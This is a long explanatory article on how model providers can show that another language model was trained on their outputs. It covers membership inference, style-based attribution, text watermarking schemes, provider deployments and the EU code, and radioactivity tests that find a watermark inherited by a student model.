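# Watermarks and planted outputs as evidence that one AI model was trained on another's text

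## Why is it hard to show that one model was trained on another's outputs?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Companies do this openly with their own language models, training a smaller, cheaper model on worked answers from a large one. Disputes arise when the teacher belongs to someone else. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*). *Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) cites February 2026 reports from Google and Anthropic of a sharp rise in this practice.

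The company that owns the teacher (the provider) can search its logs for accounts that sent suspiciously many questions. Existing industry detection mostly works this way, using request metadata and internet addresses, according to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026). But the logs only record who collected the answers. To find out whether anyone trained on them, the provider has to look for traces in the behaviour of the suspect, meaning the model that may have learned from the teacher.

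### How a model writes, and how a student learns from it

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is by dividing the scores before the conversion. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, they have roughly 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and near zero the top candidate is chosen practically every time. At ordinary temperatures, the same question gets differently worded answers. Often several next tokens would serve equally well, and deliberate marks are made through the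 choice among them.

The student learns from the teacher's finished text. Its developer collects the teacher's answers to a set of questions and fine-tunes the student on the question-answer pairs, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. At each position, training compares the student's probabilities with the token the teacher wrote, then adjusts the student's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token slightly more likely.

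Most of the value of a model's outputs for training another model lies in the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that many models write before a final answer. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that a student with 3 billion parameters (weights) scored 57.7% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, after training on full traces and 5.2% after training on final answers alone. In an experiment from *TextSeal* (2026), training on a 14-billion-parameter teacher's traces for only 5,000 problems raised a 3-billion-parameter student's score on the same test by 10–15%, from a starting score of 64.5%. Providers have reacted by hiding the traces, but this gives only limited protection. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) cite work that extracted hidden traces at scale and other work that expanded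 short summaries into synthetic traces nearly as useful for training.

Training on the teacher's answers shifts the student's weights slightly, and that shift is mixed with the effects of everything else in its training. The student contains no file of those answers that an inspector could open, so any evidence will be statistical.

### Error rates, with a coin

Suppose a gambler suspects that a coin favours heads, tosses it ten times and gets nine heads. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in 11 of the 1,024 possible sequences, about 1.1% of the time. That figure is the p-value: the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing is wrong. In a test for distillation, "nothing is wrong" means that the suspect had no exposure to the teacher's text. (The p-value is not the probability that the suspect is innocent, a difference that matters as soon as somebody wants to act on the result.)

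The gambler might call a coin crooked if it shows nine or more heads in ten tosses. His false-positive rate, the share of fair coins he wrongly calls crooked, is then 1.1%. His detection rate, the share of crooked coins he catches, depends on how crooked they are. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time shows nine or more heads in only 38% of ten-toss trials, so the rule misses most such coins. If he instead tosses each coin 100 times and sets the threshold at 62 heads, the false-positive rate stays near 1%, but he catches almost every coin with that bias.

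A teacher leaves only a very slight statistical bias in a student's text, so tests have to pool a great deal of it. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) score up to millions of tokens for a single suspect model. The false-positive rate also has to be far lower than the 5% customary in much of science, because a provider may screen many models and a false accusation is serious. At 5%, screening 1,000 innocent models would produce about 50 false accusations. Chang and colleagues report their detection rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would produce about one.

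### What the provider can see

The tests a provider can run depend on its access to the suspect model and on whether it holds the outputs that the suspect was trained on. If the suspect's developer has published the weights, or sells access that includes token probabilities, the provider can run an open-weight test. Most chatbots allow only a text-only test. The provider may hold the outputs used for training if the developer collected them through an account that the provider can identify.

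| | Open-weight test | Text-only test |
|---|---|---|
| **Known-text test** | Run the logged outputs through the suspect and read the probability it assigns to each token | Put the logged prompts to the suspect and examine what it writes |
| **Unknown-text test** | Run fresh outputs from the teacher through the suspect and read the probabilities | Put new prompts to the suspect and examine what it writes |

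Sander and colleagues regard the unknown-text case as the most realistic, since a developer can collect outputs through other people's accounts. They say watermark tests are possible in all four cells of the table, while membership inference, the usual method for unmarked text, works only in the top left cell. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues call the unknown-text case much harder and present results only for that case.

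### Asking whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a particular piece of text was in a model's training data. It relies on a model assigning higher probability to text it has trained on than to comparable text it has not. The tester therefore needs the text, which is a problem when testing for distillation. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that an outsider may have a question that the student's developer used, while the reasoning trace and answer stay private. Methods that score the complete text may then perform poorly.

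Even when the suspected training text is available, tests of whether a large model was trained on it have performed poorly. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five methods on models of up to 12 billion parameters whose training data is public. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly picked training text scores higher than a randomly picked unseen one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Outside computer code, no method exceeded 0.6. One reason is that these models go through an enormous amount of data about once, so each text has little effect on them. Another is that unseen texts can share wording with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia passages also appeared somewhere in the training data.

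Even one of the strongest known membership inference attacks has limited success under ordinary training conditions. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 comparison models to calibrate such an attack, but its AUC stayed below 0.7. Repeating the training data made the attack more successful, raising the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74 when a small model was trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

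Distilled students are slightly easier to detect because fine-tuning usually involves several passes over a small set. Chen and Du fine-tuned students for up to three passes on a teacher's traces and tried to distinguish them from students trained on independent reference answers. Judging one text at a time gave an AUC of 0.64–0.67, and at a false-positive rate of 5% the true-positive rate was below 10%. Pooling the same weak signal over 500 texts separated the two groups perfectly. But the pooled test requires the provider to have logged text that the student trained on, and to train dozens of stand-in models for comparison, some with the teacher's traces and some without. With 50 stand-ins trained without the traces, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%.

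That p-value also assumes that an innocent suspect would behave like the innocent stand-ins. Chen and Du list this assumption among their limitations, and Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that it rules out proof against commercial models. To state a false-positive rate, they argue, one must know how the suspect itself would have behaved if its developer had left out the disputed text. Nobody outside the company knows the rest of the training data or the procedure, and retraining a large model to find out is prohibitively expensive. Testing the suspect on newer text, which it cannot have seen, doesn't solve this, because newer text also differs in other ways, such as mentioning later events. I see no way around this objection for text that nobody prepared in advance.

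### When two models simply sound alike

A provider without logs may notice instead that the suspect model sounds like its own, but such resemblance is common among models with no known connection. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) documents models from different developers giving strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, sometimes with long identical passages. It suggests shared data or stray AI-written text in the training sets as possible causes. A reanalysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), attributes much of the measured similarity to the models answering the same prompt. Either explanation weakens the provider's case, since neither requires distillation.

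*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) traces some of these shared habits to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses general text. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a small instruction set that included one metaphor comparing time to a sandwich. When they then asked the model for a metaphor about time, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It adopted the sandwich metaphor only when the instruction set contained five to seven copies. So two models can share a phrase that neither took from the other, and a model can train on a phrase and show no sign of it.

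Sentence construction is better evidence than shared phrases of which "teacher" model a "student" model was trained on. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that overlapping word sequences alone do not reliably identify the teacher, but that students do adopt their teacher's preferred sequences of parts of speech. Jang and colleagues build on this in a test published in September 2026, which needs only the models' replies and no marks, logs or knowledge of the training text. They give the same prompts to the suspect and several candidate teachers, then count short grammatical patterns in the replies (one model habitually opens with "let me", another numbers its steps under headings). They then check whether the suspect is unusually close to one candidate, given how close the candidates are to each other.

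The researchers tried the test on small students they had distilled themselves. It identified the right teacher for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When they removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, it did not identify any other candidate as the teacher. This improves considerably on the method of Rawat and colleagues from two months earlier, which needs token probabilities and an earlier version of the suspect model. That method picked the true teacher out of four for all 19 of their students. But its accuracy in judging whether any candidate was the teacher fell from 83% to 60.5% for teachers absent from the calibration data, where guessing would give 50%. It never identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher when only that model's final answers were available, without its traces.

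No false positives in 19 trials is still weak support for a serious charge. Even if the 19 students were independent trials, that result would be consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 15%. The test also depends on which models are listed as candidates, and it is much worse at identifying the teacher when the list includes closely related models. Jang and colleagues themselves warn against treating such findings as conclusive evidence of a model's training history.

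### Marks that the provider plants

A provider that prepares in advance can limit the false-positive rate without knowing how an innocent model would behave, because it can supply the randomness itself. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to an article. If a model never trained on the article or anything derived from it, its ranking of the billion possible numbers cannot depend on which one the publisher drew. The chance that the drawn number lands among the model's top 1,000 is then at most 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million, whatever the model's design or training data. In general, if a test flags a model when the drawn item ranks in its top k of N equally likely alternatives, the false-positive rate is at most k/N. The provider needs no stand-in models, but the draw must be truly random and must not have influenced an innocent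 suspect.

Providers can build such randomness into their outputs in three ways. A text watermark uses a secret key to slightly bias word choices in everything the teacher writes. A student that trains on enough of this text can inherit a detectable bias, a property that Sander and colleagues call radioactivity. A canary output is a single distinctive item, like the nine-digit number, that the provider plants and later looks for in the suspect model. The third way is to choose tokens for their effect on a student. Antidistillation sampling uses a proxy model in place of the unknown student to find tokens that a student will learn less from. Xu and colleagues used the same technique to choose the tokens most likely to leave a detectable mark in any model that trains on them.

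## How does a text watermark work, and which models carry one?

The software that runs a language model uses random numbers to pick each token and normally discards them afterwards. With a text watermark, the software computes these numbers from a secret key and the last few tokens, which are called the watermark window. Anyone who has the key can later recompute the numbers for a piece of text and check whether its tokens match them more often than they would by chance. Watermarking this way doesn't change the model's weights, and the check requires only the key and the text.

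The computation is a hash, a formula that always returns the same number for the same inputs. The numbers look random to anyone without the key. Three well-known schemes use such a hash and differ in how its numbers influence the choice of token.

### Green lists

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before generating each token. The keyed number determines a shuffle that puts a fraction γ (gamma) of all tokens on the green list and the rest on the red list. The software adds a constant δ (delta) to the score of every green token, turns the scores into probabilities as usual, and samples the next token. The window then moves forward one token, so the lists change.

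Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², about 7.4. If a green token and a red token were equally likely before, the green one now comes up in 88% of the cases where one of the two is chosen.

Someone writing without the key picks green tokens at the rate γ by chance. The detector rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens among a passage's T tokens, subtracts the expected number γT, and divides by the standard deviation, √(Tγ(1−γ)). The result is a z-score, which the detector converts into a p-value using the normal distribution. In one example with γ = 0.25, a 36-token passage contained 28 green tokens, compared with the 9 expected by chance. The excess is more than seven standard deviations, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the p-value as 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

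The true figure is larger, because a normal curve is a poor approximation this far from the average. The exact calculation, the same kind used for the coin earlier, gives about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The difference doesn't change the conclusion about this passage, but a provider that quotes a p-value as evidence needs to get it right. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the z-score flags more unmarked text than it should. Even the exact calculation assumes that the key colours each token independently, whereas the original scheme fixes the size of the green list.

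Repetition can also cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article about him gains a green token every time his full name appears. A detector can avoid this by counting each combination only once.

The scheme works well on ordinary prose. In a test on 200-token passages from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the marked passages averaged 159.5 green tokens. A threshold that would flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked passages caught 98.4% of the marked ones. The missed passages were typically text that the model had largely memorized.

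### Gumbel-max, worked by hand

Green lists change what the model writes. Suppose one token has a 1% chance of being chosen and another has a 99% chance. If only the first is green, δ = 2 raises its chance to 7%, and choosing it could easily break a line of code.

The Gumbel-max scheme avoids this. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson developed the idea at OpenAI and first described it publicly in November 2022, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. An engineer there had already built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal.

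The key and the window give every candidate token v its own number R_v between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest value of R_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the probability that the model assigned to it. Suppose that the text so far is "The weather today was cold and" and that the model considers three continuations:

| Candidate | Model's probability p | Keyed number R | R^(1/p) |
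|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| windy | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

"Overcast" is chosen, although the model gave "grey" a higher probability. "Windy" had a higher keyed number than "grey" but the lowest score, because the exponent 1/p greatly reduces the scores of unlikely tokens. "Windy" would have needed a keyed number of about 0.97 to be chosen.

The exponent 1/p preserves the model's probabilities. Picking the candidate with the largest R^(1/p) is the same as picking the one with the smallest −ln(R)/p. If R is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, −ln(R)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at random at an average rate of p. An event with rate 0.6 happens before events with rates 0.3 and 0.1 in 60% of cases, so "grey" is still picked 60% of the time over many different windows.

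The detector recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1−R), which is large when R is close to 1. It doesn't need the model's probabilities. "Overcast", with an R of 0.9, contributes −ln(0.1), or 2.3. In text written without the key, R is a random number and the average contribution is 1. The total for T such tokens follows a gamma distribution, which gives the p-value directly.

*TextSeal*, which builds on this scheme, includes a proof that a marked token chosen from two equally likely words adds 1.5 to the score on average. A marked passage of 100 such tokens should therefore score about 150. An unmarked passage of the same length scores about 100, give or take 10, and reaches 150 only about six times in a million.

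These p-values are accurate in practice. *TextSeal* reports a test on one million unmarked Wikipedia passages, in which the share the detector flagged closely matched the stated false-positive rate, down to about 1 in 10,000. The detector has to skip repeated combinations here too.

### SynthID-Text

Gumbel-max has an awkward side effect. The keyed numbers replace all of the randomness, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. Google's scheme, SynthID-Text, leaves some real chance in the process. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe it as a tournament:

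1. The key and the last four tokens assign every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round of the tournament.
2. For a tournament of three rounds, the software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities. Likely tokens will usually appear among them several times.
3. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair the candidate with the higher value for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
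4. The four winners meet in a second round, with new values, and the two that remain play a final. The winner becomes the next token.

The experiments mostly used 30 rounds. Running these rounds directly would require more than a billion candidates per token, but software can instead calculate how each round changes the probabilities.

Suppose that in a single round "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely to be drawn, and the key gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0. "Grey" then wins unless both draws are "overcast", so it appears 75% of the time. After another window the values are just as likely to be reversed, so across all windows each word still appears 50% of the time.

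The detector averages the zeros and ones that the key assigns to the text's tokens across all rounds. Unmarked text averages one half, and in this example marked text would average 0.625. A z-score like the one for green lists can convert the average into a p-value. Google's researchers also trained detectors to estimate the probability that a text carries the mark. Meta's *TextSeal* rejects that approach because such an estimate has no guaranteed false-positive rate and gets worse on kinds of text that the detector has not seen. The objection seems right when the result would be used to accuse another company.

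It is less clear which scheme leaves the stronger watermark. Dathathri and colleagues found SynthID-Text easier to detect than Gumbel-max at the same text length, especially when the model had few good options for the next word. In Meta's comparison, its own variant of Gumbel-max did better than SynthID-Text.

### What "distortion-free" promises

Researchers call Gumbel-max distortion-free, and SynthID-Text too when each match has two candidates. This means only that, averaged over all possible keys, each token comes up exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. But a provider does not draw a new key for every token. Under any one key, a given window always has the same keyed numbers, so it always favours the same tokens.

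This can cause loops within a single response, because when a window recurs, the same token tends to follow it again. Dathathri and colleagues deal with this by switching the mark off whenever a window repeats within a response. Each complete response then keeps its original probability, again averaged over keys, but a collection of responses is somewhat less varied than it would be without the mark. *TextSeal* alternates at random between two keys to restore some of the variety that Gumbel-max loses.

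Lecture slides from UC San Diego describe a scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir with a stricter guarantee. It starts marking only after the text has accumulated enough randomness, so no feasible computation can tell marked from unmarked text without the key, even across many responses.

The weaker guarantee is useful for detecting distillation, though, because a student model can learn which tokens a single key favours after each window.

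Readers do not seem to notice the mark. Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a marked model and compared users' ratings across about 20 million responses. The shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, small enough to be chance. In Meta's test of *TextSeal*, people compared 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages. They judged 79% of the comparisons a tie and preferred the marked answer in 50.9% of the rest. The marked model scored one or two points lower on two coding tests. In one of them, every answer that failed only with the watermark was missing the same line of setup code. Scores varied by about as much across repeat runs with other keys, so the drop may be noise.

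### Why predictable text carries little of the mark

A watermark can only work where the model has a choice of tokens. Entropy measures how much choice it has, and is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when only one is.

Under Gumbel-max, the probability the model gave a token determines exactly how much that token adds to the score on average. A marked token with a probability of 1/10 adds an average of 2.9, and one with a probability of 1/2 adds 1.5. A token that was certain adds 1, the same as in unmarked text, because the model would have chosen it with any keyed number.

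Suppose instead that 80 of the passage's 100 tokens were certain and only 20 were choices between two equal options. The expected score falls from 150 to 110, and unmarked text scores that high about 16% of the time. The detector would need about 25 times as much text to reach the earlier level of confidence, because the mark is a fifth as strong per token and chance variation in the average score per token shrinks only with the square root of the length.

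Like this second passage, facts, sums and code often leave little choice of next word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the examples of a sentence about Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica", and "2 + 2 =", where the only correct answer is "4". Code has to be exact in many places, so it carries less of the watermark than most text, although comments leave more freedom.

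At temperature zero there is no randomness for the key to replace, so Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, restricts his scheme to models that run at a nonzero temperature. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token, as do models trained on human feedback. A scheme that worked well on the small models of 2023 may therefore leave a fainter mark in the output of a current one.

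A better detector can recover part of the loss. *TextSeal* uses a second model to estimate how much choice there was at each position, and gives predictable tokens less weight. In Meta's tests, using a small second model lowered the median p-value from about 1 in 60,000 to about 1 in 1.6 million. Using the 27-billion-parameter model that wrote the text lowered it to about 1 in 160 million.

People who distil models often want predictable text, such as solved mathematics problems and working code. In a worked solution, the watermark is mainly in the words around the calculations.

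### Who marks text

Google has marked Gemini's answers with SynthID-Text since 2024, which Dathathri and colleagues believe was the first large-scale use of a watermark of this kind. In August 2026 Search Engine Journal reported that Google described the watermark as covering text generated through the Gemini app and website. It is unclear from this description whether Google also marks text that developers buy in bulk through its programming interface (API), which is a more convenient source of training data.

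Anthropic followed in August 2026. Its plan first appeared in a help-desk article on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic said it would use a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the EU's AI Act. It is marking text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region.

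Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models that carry the mark, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The mark covers Claude's API and the main cloud services that resell Claude, so text collected in bulk should carry it. For six of the older models, Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable when the customer changes the sampling settings. Text collected from Claude before the marking began carries no mark, so a student model trained only on such text cannot have inherited one.

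According to Anthropic, a detected mark indicates that Claude was probably involved in a text at some point, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original. The absence of a mark does not show that a human wrote the text, or that no other AI did. Other providers have their own keys, so a test for Claude's mark should not flag text from Gemini, even though Anthropic and Google use forms of the same scheme.

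The mark also contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. If Anthropic found traces of it in another company's model, it could conclude that the model was probably trained on Claude's text, but it would still need its own logs to identify the account the text came from.

Anthropic's detection tool is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some businesses that have to check marks on their own Claude outputs. The tool checks a text or a file, but testing whether a model has trained on marked text takes a different procedure. Anthropic is in the best position to run that test because it holds the key.

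### The EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how companies can meet the marking duty in Article 50 of the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duty itself has applied since 2 August 2026. Signatories promise to put an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. For images and most other content, the code requires two kinds of marking, usually a watermark and signed metadata. Text needs only the watermark because plain text cannot carry metadata.

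Under the code, providers may restrict the detector to verified experts because watermarks are less reliable in fairly short texts. Signatories must also make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that users don't have to try each company's detector separately, according to the press-standards body IPTC (2026).

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the code's section for providers. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere among them, but not xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

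Some signatories have been slow to keep their promise to mark text. In August 2026, Search Engine Journal found that OpenAI's page on the subject listed marks for images and audio but not for text, although the company had a working prototype of a text watermark in 2022. OpenAI said it intended to cover more types of content over time. Meta has published *TextSeal* with its code, so it can mark text, but that doesn't show that its products use the method.

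No provider appears to have said publicly that it watermarks reasoning traces, which matter most for distillation. Anthropic comes closest, saying that watermarks will apply to "all generated text" from supported models. Taken literally, that would include the traces, but Anthropic does not mention them. The EU rules may not settle whether traces must be marked, since they are meant to help people recognise AI-written content and many providers never show users the full trace.

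## How can a watermark be found inside a model trained on marked text?

A provider that suspects distillation has to test a model rather than a piece of text. If the marked text was only a small part of the model's training data, the model may have picked up only a faint trace of the mark. The first evidence that a mark can survive training came from research on photographs.

### Radioactive images

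An image watermark normally leaves no trace in a model trained on the marked images. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues explain in *Radioactive data* (2020) that an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories, learns to ignore anything that doesn't help it choose the category. They therefore designed a mark that helps the classifier make that choice.

Such a classifier first turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, called features. It then compares the features with a stored vector for each category (another list of the same length) and picks the category whose vector fits best. For every category, the researchers chose a random direction in the space of possible features. They changed the pixels of that category's training pictures, too slightly for anyone to see, so that the features moved slightly in that direction. Because the marked dog pictures all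 lie a little further along the "dog" direction, a picture's position along it helps to identify dogs, and training tilts the vector for dogs towards it.

The test measures the angle between each category's vector and its secret direction. If the network never trained on marked pictures, the direction is random relative to the vector, and two unrelated directions in a space of that many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The distribution of the angle is known exactly, so each category gets a p-value that is valid for any network design. Fisher's method, a standard formula for pooling independent tests, combines these p-values into one.

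The researchers trained networks from scratch on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. When 1% of the photographs carried the mark, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴ for the network design they had used to create the marks. For three other designs, it ranged from 0.007 to about 1 in 8 million. Without access to the weights, they could only compare how well a network did on marked and unmarked photographs, and about 20% of the training photographs had to carry the mark for them to detect it.

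The researchers then trained a second network to imitate the outputs of a marked one. The test also detected the mark in the second network (p below 10⁻³) when at least 2% of the first network's training photographs carried it.

### Why a student learns the mark in pieces

Sander and colleagues took the word "radioactive" from this work, but they didn't need to design a special mark. An ordinary text watermark is a pattern in the choice of tokens, and a language model is trained to predict those tokens. A student therefore can't learn from the text without also learning from the mark, whereas an image classifier can learn its task without learning a mark.

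However, the student learns many separate tendencies, each tied to a watermark window that occurred in its marked training text. Suppose the provider's key puts "nice" on the green list after "weather is". The teacher then writes "the weather is nice" more often than it otherwise would, and a student trained on its text becomes slightly more likely to write it too. This doesn't affect what the student writes after "food is", because the hash gives every window its own unrelated green list.

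Most two-token windows never occur in the marked training text. The Llama models in these experiments have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about a billion different windows. A training text of 14 million tokens can contain at most 14 million of them, and in practice contains far fewer because common phrases recur. After a window that was absent from the marked text, the student produces green tokens at the chance rate.

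If the provider runs its ordinary detector over the student's answers, a few slightly biased tokens are hard to detect among many unbiased ones. Sander and colleagues found this approach too weak to be useful, so they focused their tests on windows where the student could have learned the bias.

### Looking in the right places

With access to the weights, the provider can use what Sander and colleagues call reading mode:

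1. The provider takes marked text written by its own teacher, preferably of the kind that the suspect probably trained on.
2. It runs this text through the suspect and records, at every position, which token the suspect rates as most likely to come next.
3. It uses the key and the preceding tokens of the teacher's text to work out the green list for that position.
4. It counts how many of the suspect's predictions are green.

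The test ignores the token the teacher wrote at each position, since that token carries the teacher's mark whether or not the suspect is a student. The teacher's text is still useful because it contains windows that a student would have seen in training. In a known-text test, the text is the same text the student trained on. In an unknown-text test, the provider uses fresh outputs from the teacher, which share many short windows with the older ones. The test also takes little compute. Running a million tokens through a 7-billion-parameter suspect took about two hours on one graphics processor.

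In a text-only test, the suspect model writes the text, so the provider cannot choose the windows of tokens. The provider can only prompt the model and discard most of its output. Sander and colleagues score a token only if the window before it also appears in the teacher's marked text.

This filter helped most when the provider knew the training text. In one such test, where 1% of the student's training text was marked, it lowered the p-value after 75,000 tokens from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹². When the provider did not know the text and 10% of it was marked, the average p-value fell only from 10⁻⁴·⁷ to 10⁻⁵·², although the weakest of the ten runs improved from 0.013 to 0.004.

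### Results by marked share and access

In the main experiment, the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat. It generated 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, using a green-list watermark with a two-token window, γ = 0.25 and δ = 3. It also generated unmarked instructions and answers. Sander and colleagues mixed the two into six training sets of equal size, with marked shares of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 100%, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 model on each for three passes. Because all the text came from the same teacher, the students differed only in how much of their training text was marked. All six students scored about the same on standard benchmarks.

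The table shows the marked share at which each test gave a clear result.

| | Open-weight test | Text-only test |
|---|---|---|
| **Known-text test** | p below 10⁻³⁰ at a 1% share | p below 10⁻¹⁰ at a 1% share |
| **Unknown-text test** | p below 10⁻⁵ at a 5% share | p below 10⁻⁵ at about a 10% share |

The known-text results are so strong partly because a student tends to reproduce the marked answers when it is given its training questions again. In the unknown-text case, the text-only test also took more work than the open-weight one. The researchers sent the student roughly 10,000 prompts and collected 1.5 million tokens, 600,000 of which remained after filtering. The open-weight test scored 225,000 tokens.

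A provider's logs may contain many outputs that the student's developer collected and then threw away, or that went to other customers. The open-weight test can still work when the student trained on only a small fraction of the tested outputs. With a marked share of 5%, it gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰ when the student had trained on a tenth of them. When the student had trained on one in a thousand, the average was 10⁻⁵·⁸, about as good as with fresh text. Membership inference, which needs no watermark, worked in the same setting only when the student had trained on more than about 2% of the tested outputs.

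These p-values are averages of the exponent over repeated runs, so a single run can give a weaker result. Sander and colleagues note that such an average is not strictly a p-value. The runs tested the same student on different text, so they show how much the result depends on the test text, but not how much it would change if the student were retrained. The researchers do not offer 5% as a general threshold, since the share needed depends on the watermark and the fine-tuning.

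How clearly the watermark shows may also depend on the rest of the training data. When Sander and colleagues kept the marked share at 10% but replaced the unmarked teacher text with human-written instructions and answers, the average p-value in the open-weight test fell from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³². They suggest that the human text shared fewer word sequences with the marked text. Unmarked text from the same teacher presumably dilutes the watermark's bias by training the student on many of the same windows without it. If so, the main experiment was a fairly hard test, and a student trained on a mix of one provider's outputs and text from elsewhere could show the mark more clearly.

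Some watermarks carry a short message as well as a yes-or-no signal. The researchers tried one with messages of 8, 16 and 32 bits, and partly recovered the message from the student's answers in a known-text, text-only test. They recovered more of it when a larger share of the training text was marked and when the message was shorter. A provider could use such a message to identify which version of its model, or which customer's account, the training text came from.

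### How small an excess is enough

The open-weight test scored 225,000 tokens. With γ = 0.25, a model that never trained on marked text should pick about 56,250 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(225,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 205. A p-value of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to 4.27 standard deviations above the average, so the student needs about 876 extra green tokens to reach it. That is a green rate of 25.39% instead of 25%, or one extra green token in every 257 tokens.

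The text-only test scored 600,000 tokens, so an excess of 1,430 green tokens, or 0.24 percentage points, would have been enough for detection. It could therefore detect a weaker bias than the open-weight test could, but it needed about twice the share of marked text in the training data. The watermark is evidently much weaker in text the student generates than in its predictions on the teacher's text.

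A test this sensitive can also easily give a false positive. If a model that was never trained on the marked text picks green tokens 25.39% of the time for some unrelated reason, the provider gets the same p-value of 10⁻⁵. Sander and colleagues show a similar problem with an older kind of watermark, which replaces words with chosen synonyms. Its test assumes that ordinary text uses each synonym at a fixed rate. On ten lines of unmarked answers, the test correctly found no sign of a watermark, with a p-value of 0.76. On 1,000 lines, the p-value fell to 9 × 10⁻¹³ because the assumed rates were slightly wrong and the error grew with every line.

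A keyed watermark needs no such assumption about word frequencies, but repeated text can still upset the calculation.

### Repetition and copying

Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) report an extreme example in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*. An unmarked 256-token text about a genus of insects repeated the same formatting tokens, which happened to be green, so it got a p-value of 10⁻²¹. They then tested Kirchenbauer and colleagues' remedy, which scores each combination of window and token only once. On 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten keys each, the false-positive rates matched the stated ones.

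Testing a model adds another problem because the model can copy green tokens from its input. Suppose the provider gives the suspect a marked text that begins "The weather is nice" and later repeats "the weather is". The suspect will probably predict "nice" because the phrase appeared earlier in the text. A model that was never trained on the teacher's output would do the same, and the test would count a green token that the teacher chose as the model's own. The same problem arises in a text-only test if a marked prompt asks the suspect to repeat a sentence.

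Sander and colleagues therefore added a second rule. In a text-only test, they skip every window that already appears in the prompt, and in an open-weight test, they skip every window that appeared earlier in the text given to the suspect model.

They checked both rules on a student trained only on unmarked text, where the p-value should average 0.5. When they scored each combination once but left out the rule against copying, the p-value averaged below 10⁻³⁰ in the text-only test and 0.053 in the open-weight test. A provider that made this mistake in the text-only test would have had what looked like overwhelming evidence against a model that was not trained on marked text. With both rules, the averages rose to 0.42 and 0.46.

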